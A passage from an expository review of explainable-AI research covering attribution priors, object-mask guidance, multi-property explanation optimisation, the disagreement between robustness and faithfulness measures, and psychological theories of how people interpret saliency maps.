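| L1 penalty on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Descriptions as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Prior from random descriptions | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Prior from real descriptions | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

The prior helped only when the descriptions were real, which suggests that the biological facts were useful. But its advantage over a simple L1 penalty was no larger than the standard errors, so the evidence is weak at best.

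An advantage of the method is that g can itself be explained. For drug response, Weinberger and colleagues found that g predicted a gene's importance mostly from how central the gene is in the network of gene activity. Biologists already suspected that highly central genes drive cancer.

The design has two weaknesses. First, g gives each gene a single expected importance for all patients, so the penalty discourages f from relying on a gene for only some of them. Weinberger and colleagues accept that this makes the method unsuitable for tasks such as image classification. Second, g learns from f's own attributions. If f has picked up a spurious pattern shared by genes with similar descriptions, g will learn it too, and the penalty will reinforce it.

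### Word importance from a language model

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* replaces the human annotator with a language model, Llama-3-8B. The model being trained is RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that sorts users' messages by intent. These intents are easy to confuse. For example, requests to set an alarm and to check one both contain "alarm", so an attribution prior that highlights that word doesn't help separate them. The paper reports this problem with LIME, which explains an output by fitting a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of the input.

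The paper's own method, Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP), puts the full list of possible intents into Llama's prompt, so that words that distinguish them should matter more. It then makes 100 copies of a message with random words masked and records the probability pᵢ that Llama gives to the correct intent for each copy. The word scores α are the solution of

$$\min_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{100}(z_i - \alpha^\top m_i)^2 + 0.1\,\|\alpha\|^2, \qquad z_i = -\frac{1}{\log p_i},$$

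where mᵢ has a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word masked. A word gets a high score if keeping it tends to raise z. This is close to LIME, so the list of intents is the main new ingredient.

The formula for z is meant to handle very small probabilities, but it also magnifies differences between probabilities near 1. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increases z by about 9, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases z by about 90. The scores may therefore depend mostly on copies for which Llama was nearly certain.

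The hybrid prior combines the CAP scores with LIME scores from Llama and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa model trained earlier, taking either the mean or the maximum for each word. Training adds the squared distance between this prior and the integrated gradients of the RoBERTa model being trained to the usual loss. The table gives results, in percent, for Banking77, a set of 13,083 messages from bank customers with 77 intents. "Altered" is accuracy on messages rewritten to mislead the classifier. Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence when the highlighted words are deleted (higher is better), and sufficiency is the loss when only those words are kept (lower is better).

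| Prior | Accuracy | Altered | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 70.3 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.0 | 77.9 | 61.8 | 32.8 |
| LIME | 92.8 | 75.9 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| CAP | 93.4 | 78.2 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Hybrid | 93.5 | 85.0 | 68.2 | 24.0 |

The improvements in comprehensiveness and sufficiency are good evidence that the classifier's attributions became more faithful, because both measure how the output changes when the input is altered. The gain on altered messages is less convincing. GPT-4o wrote those messages by adding or substituting keywords taken from CAP's own scores, which favours models trained on those scores. For substitutions, GPT-4o was also instructed to make the message fit the other intent, so the original label may no longer have been correct.

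Much of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a language model. The prior from the earlier RoBERTa model did almost as well as CAP on altered messages. With five training examples per intent, it gave the best accuracy on Banking77 (79.1%, against 78.6% for the hybrid and 74.0% without a prior). The paper doesn't include a test with random priors, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from adding any penalty at all.

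*Learning to Explain* (2026) takes a simpler approach and asks language models to highlight the words that justify a label. It chose its prompts by comparing the highlights with human ones on a data set of hateful posts, and kept only examples that the language model labeled correctly. But a model can label an example correctly and still highlight the wrong words. The cost of the queries also limited one data set to about 6,000 examples.

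### Object masks as incomplete hints

A human mask can also be too strict. The water around a bird is legitimate evidence that the bird is a duck, even though the water lies outside the bird's outline. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats masks as weak guidance that may leave out valid evidence, and penalises a region outside the mask only if the model is found to depend on it.

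They divide an image into 50 regions and score any set S of regions by

$$F(S) = p(y \mid \text{only } S \text{ visible}) + 1 - p(y \mid S \text{ hidden}),$$

where p is the model's probability for the correct class y. A search picks the region with the highest score and then keeps adding the region that raises F most, up to ten regions. There are two penalties:

- The deviation loss applies if the first region lies outside the mask, and equals that region's score.
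- The redundancy loss adds up the increases in F from later regions outside the mask.

Suppose the first region is a patch of water. The patch alone gives "duck" a probability of 0.7, and the image without it gives 0.4. Its score is 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3, which is also the deviation loss. Adding the duck's head then raises F to 1.6 without any penalty, and adding a patch of sky raises it to 1.7, which gives a redundancy loss of 0.1. Each loss has a weight of 0.5, so together they add 0.5 × (1.3 + 0.1) = 0.7 to the training loss.

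These losses consist of the model's outputs on partly hidden images. To lower them, the model has to respond differently when a region is hidden, whereas it can lower a gradient penalty by changing only its gradients. To avoid interfering too much with the main task, Chen and colleagues apply the losses every tenth training step, and only to images that the model classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence.

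They fine-tuned three existing image models on two data sets with object masks. The baselines included the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and two ways of using the same masks without attributions, which either blank out the background of some training images or replace it with another. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Data and model | Fine-tuning only | Gradient penalty | Background blanked | Background replaced | Chen and colleagues |
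|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet | 41.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

Every method that used the masks reached about 56%, so the rise from 41.2% to 55.9% came from the information in the masks and hardly depended on how it was used. Over all six rows, the new method averages 68.6%, against 67.6% for blanking the background and 67.3% for replacing it, and it beats both in three rows. The new method also made each pass through the data 1.8 to 10.9 times slower.

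Chen and colleagues then applied the method to AgentCPM-GUI, a model that looks at a phone screenshot, writes a short line of reasoning and taps the screen. The human hint is a box around the correct button, and F is the sum of the model's probabilities for all the words in its reasoning and action. They collected 936 tasks. The model tapped the correct button 89.2% of the time when trained with the new method, compared with 84.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% for fine-tuning on screenshots with the button's surroundings masked or blurred, and 87.7% for reinforcement learning with a reward for correct taps.

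All four percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, where they would correspond to 55, 56, 57 and 58 successes. With one training run per method, a difference of three successes is too small to establish that the method works. Chen and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Better maps and actual reliance

A penalty can shrink a feature's attribution without reducing the feature's influence on the output. To find out whether a penalty has changed what a model relies on, researchers need test data in which the shortcut no longer works.

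Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built such data from chest X-rays. X-rays can be taken from the front or from behind, and in the training data 90% of the patients with pneumonia had one of these views. In the test data the relationship was reversed. Doctors had marked the regions that showed the disease. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between gradient maps and the marked regions (their shared area divided by their combined area):

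| Training | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the regions shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises the slope of the difference between the two class scores, so it lacks the factor that weakens Ross and colleagues' penalty when a model's prediction is uncertain. This may be one reason it did better. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal responses to the full image and to a copy in which the pixels outside the marked regions are shuffled, and doesn't use attributions. It gave by far the best predictions, although its maps overlapped with the marked regions slightly less than those of the ordinary network. GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than chance.

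Part of the explanation may be that the view affects the whole X-ray, including the marked regions, so a network can use it without relying on anything outside them. In an artificial data set with the shortcut in its own corner of the image, maps and predictions did improve together. The maps may also be unfaithful, but ActDiff's maps were no better with integrated gradients or a test that hid parts of the image. Viviano and colleagues caution that they studied small data sets with extreme shifts. They also found that ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when there was no shortcut to remove.

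Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They measured whether a model is "right for the right reasons" by changing its input in three ways:

- Sufficiency is its accuracy when it sees only the objects that people marked as important.
- Uncertainty is its confidence when it sees only unimportant objects, which should be low.
- Invariance is how often its answer stays the same when unimportant objects are added to the important ones.

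These three measures did not help to predict how well models would cope with a different mix of questions and answers, although they look like better tests than overlap between maps because they measure the model's behaviour. On its own, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted data. Adding all three measures to the prediction gave a correlation of 0.852.

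The training method of Ying and colleagues combines a penalty on attributions with training on partly hidden images. On one data set, it raised accuracy under distribution shift from 36.8% to 43.8%, while the same method with random annotations lowered it to 33.3%, so the human annotations were responsible for the gain. But the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human annotations fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Across individual questions, agreement with the human annotations was associated with correct answers only when the attributions were also faithful, as judged by deleting and keeping objects.

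In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. At test time the shortcut was random. Penalties on attributions raised the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even these gains are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothes.

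Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make attribution penalties stricter by penalising the output's largest slope with respect to the masked features within a distance ε of a training example, instead of the slope at the example itself. If that slope never exceeds δ, changing the masked features by up to ε can change the output by at most δε. This would guarantee a limit on the model's reliance on those features, but finding the largest slope exactly is infeasible for large networks. Ghitu and colleagues offer two approximations that search for steep points and may miss some, and a third that calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the slope. They report 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods.

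### Savings in annotation and new errors

| Source of the prior | What people supply | Errors it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | A mask for some or all examples | Masks leave out valid context and cannot isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image |
| Feature descriptions | A few facts per feature, whatever the number of examples | One importance for every case; the model's own bad habits reinforced |
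| Language model | A prompt and the list of labels | The language model's mistakes and word associations |
| Earlier version of the model | Nothing beyond the usual labels | The earlier model's biases |

Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on 20% of the examples can be enough. If that held for Simonyan and colleagues' training images, the masks would cost about $8,600 instead of $43,000. CAP needs no human annotation, but at 100 queries per message, it needs 1.3 million for all of Banking77. Feature descriptions are easiest to get where public databases already contain them, as with genes.

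When masks are already available, the experiments support first using them to hide or replace parts of the training images, which is simple and often works at least as well as an attribution penalty. A penalty is more useful when the shortcut can't be cut out of the image, although its benefits there have been small. The best check on either method is accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, which requires knowing or suspecting what the shortcut is.

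## Computing the explanation that best meets stated properties

Attribution penalties and masks are only useful to people who can train the model, but an auditor usually has to explain a model that is already trained. For this case, Tadesse and colleagues write each desired property as a loss, a number that is low when the explanation has the property. They then compute the explanation with the lowest weighted sum of losses.

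### The losses

Suppose we want to explain a model f at several inputs. Let wₙ be the explanation of input xₙ, with one number wₙd for each feature d. The four losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{faithfulness:}\quad & \sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2 \\
\text{robustness:}\quad & \sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'}\,\lVert w_n - w_{n'}\rVert^2 \\
\text{smoothness:}\quad & \sum_n\sum_{d,d'} \tilde S_{dd'}\,(w_{nd} - w_{nd'})^2 \\
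\text{complexity:}\quad & \sum_n\sum_d |w_{nd}|
\end{aligned}$$

∇f(xₙ) is the model's gradient at xₙ. S gives the similarity between two inputs, and S̃ gives the similarity between two features, such as neighbouring pixels. Robustness therefore compares the explanations of different inputs, while smoothness compares features within one explanation.

The gradient is the most faithful explanation under the narrow definition of faithfulness used here, and it needs no optimisation. The method is therefore useful only to people who also want one of the other properties, and adding one can never make the explanation more faithful by this definition.

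### Two small examples

The function f(x) = x² has slope 1 at x = 0.5 and slope 3 at x = 1.5. Let a and b be the explanations of these two inputs. If we count the pair once and give robustness a weight of λ, we have to minimise

$$(a-1)^2 + (b-3)^2 + \lambda(a-b)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives a − 1 + λ(a − b) = 0 and b − 3 − λ(a − b) = 0. Adding these equations gives a + b = 4, and subtracting them gives b − a = 2/(1 + 2λ), so

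$$a = 2 - \frac{1}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad b = 2 + \frac{1}{1+2\lambda}.$$

| λ | a and b | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.67 and 2.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| very large | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

As λ grows, both explanations approach 2. This is the average slope between the two inputs, because f rises by 2 from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5, but it is not the slope at either input.

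The lender's linear model has a slope of 0.5 for income and −2 for missed payments. These slopes are the same for every applicant, so faithfulness and robustness don't conflict. But faithfulness still conflicts with the other two properties:

- A complexity weight of 1 moves each number towards zero by ½, which gives 0 for income and −1.5 for missed payments. The explanation leaves out income although the model uses it.
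- A smoothness weight of 1, treating the two features as similar, gives −0.33 and −1.17. Income now has the wrong sign, as if earning more lowered the score.

### Finding the minimum

If all the inputs are known in advance, the faithfulness, robustness and smoothness losses are sums of squares, and quadratic programming can find their exact minimum. The complexity loss needs extra variables and constraints, as does a version of the robustness loss that uses the largest difference between explanations instead of the sum.

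The problem is harder when inputs arrive one at a time. A robust explanation of one input depends on the explanations of its neighbours, which depend on those of their own neighbours, and so on. Solving the problem therefore requires finding a function that assigns an explanation to every possible input.

Tadesse and colleagues prove that, without the complexity loss, this is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements and an assumption about how strongly its values at different points are correlated. Here the measurements are the model's gradients at a sample of inputs, and the assumed correlations encode robustness and smoothness. The estimate approaches the best explanation function as the sample grows.

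The equivalence requires S to be minus the inverse of the correlation function. For the bell-shaped function that Tadesse and colleagues use, this makes some of the weights negative. With three equally spaced inputs, one length scale apart, each pair of neighbours has a weight of about 1.5, but the outer pair has a weight of about −0.7. The outer pair therefore adds less to the loss the more its two explanations differ, which few users would expect of a robustness loss.

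### Tests against existing methods

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE. The last two also handle several properties. AGG takes weighted averages of existing explanations, and MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to search for good compromises between properties. The main test used eight functions of three features, such as sums of cubes, sines or exponentials, and treated all pairs of inputs as equally similar.

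For most functions, only their own method covered the whole range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. This was expected, since the method directly minimises the losses used for scoring.

SmoothGrad can make explanations less faithful without making them more stable, even though people use it for stability and its noise level δ is supposed to control how stable they are. For a sum of cubes, the slope in each feature is 3x², and averaging it over noisy copies of the input gives 3x² + 3δ². Every explanation shifts by the same amount, so they differ from each other as much as before but are less faithful. For exponentials, averaging multiplies every slope by the same factor, which is 1.65 when δ is 1. This makes the explanations less faithful and more different from each other. Tadesse and colleagues observed both effects.

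SHAP also had higher losses on some functions. Tadesse and colleagues suggest this may be because it has no adjustable setting. A likelier reason is that SHAP values are contributions rather than slopes. For f = x at x = 2, with a baseline of zero, the contribution is 2 and the slope is 1. Scoring SHAP by its distance from the gradient therefore penalises it even when its contributions are correct.

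On small problems, the method took less than 0.01 seconds for each choice of weights, compared with 0.13 for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 40.5 for MOFAE. For a cubic function, its choice of the most important feature was fairly stable. Agreement between three weightings was 0.78 to 0.85, where 1 means identical choices, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 between different SmoothGrad settings.

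They also applied the Gaussian process version to ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs. The total loss quickly approached its lowest possible value as they sampled gradients from more images, up to 1,000 others. On single photographs, SmoothGrad improved robustness but not smoothness, so what people call noise in a saliency map includes two separate problems, a lack of robustness and a lack of smoothness.

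Tadesse and colleagues name scalability as a limitation, especially when the problem requires quadratic programming. They suggest training a network to produce the explanations. *DeepFaith* (2025) describes one way to do this. It uses ten faithfulness measures to filter explanations from existing methods, trains a network to imitate the explanations that remain, and gradually shifts the training towards a faithfulness loss. The trained network doesn't need access to the model, which saves time, but its explanations won't reflect later changes to the model.

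### One name for several formulas

The weights are meaningful only if people agree on the formula for each property. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report that a survey by Subhash and colleagues found over 100 formulas for properties of explanations, including more than 23 for robustness.

Subhash and colleagues describe three common ones. Each considers how the explanation changes when the input moves by up to a distance r:

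- Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation.
- Local stability is the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input.
- Average sensitivity is the average change in the explanation.

Lower values mean a more robust explanation in each case, but the formulas can disagree completely. Consider three possible explanations of a one-feature model near x = 0, with r = 1:

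| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Local stability | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, as 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Jumps from 0 to 0.1 just above x = 0 | 0.1 | unlimited | 0.05 |
| Is 0, except for a spike of height 1 between 0.90 and 0.92 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

The jump is the most robust by max-sensitivity, the steady rise by local stability and the spike by average sensitivity.

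Faithfulness has the same problem. Nofshin and colleagues call an explanation w faithful if multiplying it by the input reproduces the model's output near that input. For x² near x = 1.5, the output is about 2.25, so the most faithful w is about 2.25/1.5 = 1.5. Tadesse and colleagues' formula instead gives 3, the slope of x² at that point.

Improving one faithfulness measure doesn't reliably improve another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports this for the written reasoning of language models. In one case, optimising one measure changed another by −0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.036).

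### When robustness costs faithfulness

Subhash and colleagues give two good reasons to want robust explanations. Users tend to apply an explanation to similar inputs, and an attacker could alter a medical image imperceptibly so that the explanation points away from a tumour while the diagnosis stays the same.

Whether robustness reduces faithfulness depends partly on the model. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a robust model's explanations are already robust. Smoothing other models before explaining them can make their explanations more robust, but Tan and Tian prove that with SmoothGrad this can also make the explanations less faithful. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also treats smoothing as replacing the network with a simpler one, and measures the loss of faithfulness by how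 much more slowly the replacement varies than the original.

Other papers are more optimistic. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers an explanation's worst error in predicting output changes at nearby inputs. This error cannot be small if the explanation varies much more than the model does, so making the explanation steadier may also make it more faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust explanations should generally help uncover faithful ones.

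These views are compatible because they measure faithfulness differently. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x).$$

The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but the slope, 1 + cos(100x), swings between 0 and 2. A robust explanation would give a slope of 1 everywhere, which is a large error at x = 0, where the slope is 2, if faithfulness means matching the gradient. But if x rises from 0 to 0.5, the output rises by 0.497. The robust explanation predicts a rise of 0.5, while the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 1. The robust explanation is therefore more faithful than the gradient to larger changes, though less faithful to tiny ones.

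However, a constant explanation is perfectly robust for any model, even one without a steady trend. The argument that robustness leads to faithfulness therefore needs a separate check of faithfulness.

### Finding out which property a task needs

Nofshin and colleagues studied which properties help people with three tasks: deciding whether a model used a forbidden feature, predicting whether its output would go down if one feature changed, and predicting the output itself. Testing every combination of task and property on people would be expensive, so they first ran the study with simulated users.

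They compared explanations that were sparse, robust, both or neither, each as faithful as possible given its required properties. The simulated user was a small decision tree that learned from ten examples with correct answers. One version had limited attention and predicted the output by multiplying and adding up only the two features with the largest attributions. The explanations differed clearly in ten of the 18 conditions, which combined three tasks, three artificial models and two kinds of user.

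They then tested four conditions on people. The questions were about the health of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not use prior knowledge. Each participant studied ten examples and answered 30 questions. Of 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of ten participants for each type of explanation in each condition.

| Task | Best in simulation | Results for all participants |
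|---|---|---|
| Was the forbidden feature used? | Faithful | Faithful was best |
| How would the output change? | Robust | Robust was clearly better only than sparse |
| What is the output? | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful was better than sparse and robust combined |
| What is the output, under time pressure? | Sparse | No significant differences |

Of the 17 differences found in simulation, 7 were significant among people, and none was significantly reversed. Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 of the 17 held. This second figure is less convincing because selecting people by their scores removes much of the variation that the test should account for. Nofshin and colleagues also chose models, conditions and questions that were likely to show differences. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that simulations can identify promising explanations, but it provides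 little evidence about how often the choice of property matters in practice.

The result for forbidden features is the strongest and the easiest to explain. The model often used the forbidden feature only slightly, with an attribution of about 0.05. Sparse explanations rounded this down to zero, just as the complexity loss removed income from the lender's explanation. One participant noticed that the forbidden feature had an attribution of 0 even when the correct answer was that the model had used it.

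For the question about changes, the model had a steady trend with ripples on top. The gradient described the ripples, while the robust explanation described the trend, which mattered more for changes of the size in question. But this may not be why robust explanations helped. According to their notes, many participants who received them worked out the trend from the examples and ignored the explanations. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed may have been easier to ignore.

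### What visible weights settle

With explicit weights, readers can see how much faithfulness was traded for robustness or simplicity, and can repeat the calculation with other weights. This is an improvement over SmoothGrad's noise level, which can reduce faithfulness without improving robustness. But the weights don't determine which compromise is right, and their meaning depends on less visible choices.

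The unit of measurement is one such choice. If the lender records income in tens of thousands of dollars instead of thousands, the slope for income changes from 0.5 to 5. With the same complexity weight of 1, the explanation then gives income a value of 4.5, so income goes from being left out to being the most important feature. The method therefore lacks the affine scale invariance that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to characterise integrated gradients.

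The explanations also depend on the number of inputs, N. If all pairs are equally similar and each counts once, each explanation's distance from the average is 1/(1 + λN) of its gradient's distance. With λ = 1, that is a third for two applicants and about 1% for 100. An applicant's explanation would therefore change if the lender explained more decisions at once. Averaging the losses instead of adding them solves this problem, but the explanation still depends on who the other applicants are.

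*Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* offers two alternatives to a weighted sum, for a related kind of explanation. One is to show users all the compromises that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The other is to rank the properties in strict order of priority. Nofshin and colleagues impose sparsity or robustness first and then maximise faithfulness, whereas Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising robustness subject to a minimum level of faithfulness. The order affects the result in the x² example, where requiring complete robustness gives 2 and 2, while allowing a faithfulness loss of at most 0.5 gives 1.5 and 2.5.

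Setting a limit on unfaithfulness is safer when the person choosing the weights has an interest in the result. A lender whose model makes slight use of a forbidden feature could publish a complexity weight just large enough to remove that feature from every explanation. Readers would see the weight without learning from the explanations that the model uses the feature. An auditor should also ask for the unmodified gradients, or change the feature and see whether the output changes.

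## Psychological axioms: what people prefer in explanations and infer from them

The method of Tadesse and colleagues requires someone to choose which properties an explanation should have, and psychology is an obvious source. A psychological preference axiom requires explanations to have a property because people prefer, or better understand, explanations that have it. Unlike the dummy and completeness axioms, which concern the model, it rests on facts about readers, so satisfying it may not make explanations more faithful.

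### Fewer causes, wider scope and coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe, cites fewer causes and accounts for more events. The psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall tested the preferences for fewer causes and wider scope with short stories. In one, Cheryl has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. Some participants rated explanations that each covered one symptom (she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis or has a stomach virus), some rated all three causes together, and some rated a single cause, pregnancy. People preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms.

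This may partly be good reasoning about probability. If each of the four causes independently has a 1% chance, pregnancy is 10,000 times as likely as the other three together. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo therefore told participants how common the diseases were, and in some cases made the combination of causes more likely than the single cause. Many people still chose the single cause, and switched only when the combination was much more likely.

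*From Probability to Consilience* (2020) describes people's choices between explanations as combining a value for how well an explanation fits the data with a constant penalty for elaborate explanations. Tadesse and colleagues' weighted sum has the same form when it combines faithfulness with complexity.

People also tend to leave out causes that are always present. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. The psychologists Hilton and Slugoski argue that people select abnormal conditions as explanations, whereas oxygen is present at every launch.

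The preference for simplicity has limits. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied explanations from a reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing. They shortened its explanations by removing up to three kinds of information: steps that only restate a fact, rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, and background knowledge. They asked people to rate a shorter and a longer version side by side, and analysed the answers of 111 participants.

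People usually preferred the longer version. Average agreement with "I understand why the prediction has been made" was 6.4 out of 7 when the explanation included both the rules and the background knowledge, and 5.3 when it included neither. Participants commented that the rules helped them see how the facts fitted together. But adding the restated facts made little difference to understanding (5.8 with them, 5.7 without). People also saw no use in being told that 35 degrees is more than 25 in an explanation of a heatwave.

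Blom and colleagues conclude that coherence and relevance matter more than the number of causes. Five defence experts gave similar answers. How strongly people prefer longer explanations is less certain, because two of the five questions asked whether the explanation was detailed enough and complete, which favours length. The study measured satisfaction and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

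### Turning preferences into constraints

Some researchers derive axioms directly from people. Kapteijns, in *Evaluating as a human*, bases axioms for explanations on interviews. More often, researchers turn a general finding into a formula, which can lose part of the finding.

Work on feature attribution usually treats simplicity as sparsity. But people liked the pregnancy explanation because one cause accounted for everything, whereas a sparsity penalty shortens the list of features without making the remaining ones account for more. If a model adds up ten features with a slope of 0.5 each, Tadesse and colleagues' method with a complexity weight of 1 gives all ten an attribution of zero, which is as simple as possible but explains nothing. Sparsity penalties used in training at least change the model, so a short explanation of it may become true.

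Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, also object to treating sparsity as a synonym for interpretability. The effect of sparsity may depend on the reader's expertise, the task and the way the explanation looks, and a penalty on complexity does not account for how people draw conclusions. A fixed weight on sparsity also cannot reflect the results of experiments cited by Blom and colleagues, in which people's satisfaction rose faster with detail when the event being explained was complex.

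Wider scope could become a requirement that one explanation apply to many inputs. This is a form of robustness and can reduce faithfulness, as it did for x². Completeness is closer to what Cheryl's story tested, because it requires an explanation to account for the whole output.

An attribution can reflect people's preference for abnormal causes and still be faithful. Suppose a model of the Challenger explosion is x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if there is oxygen and x₂ is 1 if a seal is faulty. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each cause ½. If the baseline is instead an ordinary launch, (1, 0), both methods give the seal 1 and the oxygen 0. Both attributions are correct, and the second answers the question people usually have in mind.

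Coherence with existing beliefs is harder to handle, because it affects what people infer about the model as well as how much they like an explanation.

### How readers interpret a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people treat an AI system much as they treat another person. Before seeing an explanation, people expect the AI to decide as they would. When they see a saliency map for a picture, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more they believe the AI chose it.

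Bayes' rule combines the initial expectation with this comparison. For a picture x, a saliency map e and a label c, the reader's belief that the AI chose c is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}.$$

P(c | x) is the belief without a map. The other factor, p(e | c, x), measures how likely the reader would be to give the map e as a justification for c. It comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, which holds that people's tendency to treat one thing like another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar:

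$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda d_c}, \qquad d_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_i e_i\,r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}.$$

Here r is the map that people would draw for label c, and i runs over the pixels. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they highlight entirely different pixels. λ sets how quickly belief falls with the distance d, and is the only number that has to be fitted to data. (The e in front of the exponent is the usual constant, 2.718.)

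Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a thin object beside it, and the reader must guess whether the AI labelled it A, "toaster", or B, "quill". The reader starts with a belief of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. For A the reader would mark only the toaster, and for B only the thin object. The AI's map gives 0.1 to the toaster, 0.8 to the thin object and 0.6 to the background. Its similarity is then about 0.1 to the reader's map for A and 0.8 to the map for B, so the distances are 0.9 and 0.2. With λ = 2, the factor λ cancels and

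$$P(B \mid e, x) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-0.4}}{0.8\,e^{-1.8} + 0.2\,e^{-0.4}} = \frac{0.134}{0.132 + 0.134} \approx 0.50.$$

The map has raised the reader's belief in "quill" from 0.2 to about one half.

The formula also limits how much a map can change the odds. Distances lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 2 the odds can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. No map could make a reader who starts out more than 88% sure of "toaster" consider "quill" the likelier answer.

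### Testing the theory

Yang, Folke and Shafto preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. They used 89 photographs, of which the image classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants judged which of two labels the classifier had given it. One label was correct, and the other was the classifier's incorrect label or, if the classifier had been right, a label it often confused with the correct one.

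After exclusions, 41 people made these choices without saliency maps, which provided a measure of initial beliefs, and 46 made them with maps. Another 65 people drew the regions important for the correct labels, and 72 drew those for the alternative labels.

Without maps, people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. Maps raised the share of correct guesses about the AI from 33% to 47% on photographs it had got wrong, but lowered the share from 86% to 83% on those it had got right. The maps made people's guesses worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

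The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of correct guesses on each photograph. The registered plan did not include this figure, and it probably overstates how well the theory explains the way people read maps, because the predictions also use the initial beliefs, which already separate the photographs the AI got right from those it got wrong.

In a more informative, registered comparison, adding the maps to the initial beliefs reduced the mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). This is a real but modest improvement, about the same as a typical error falling from 0.20 to 0.16.

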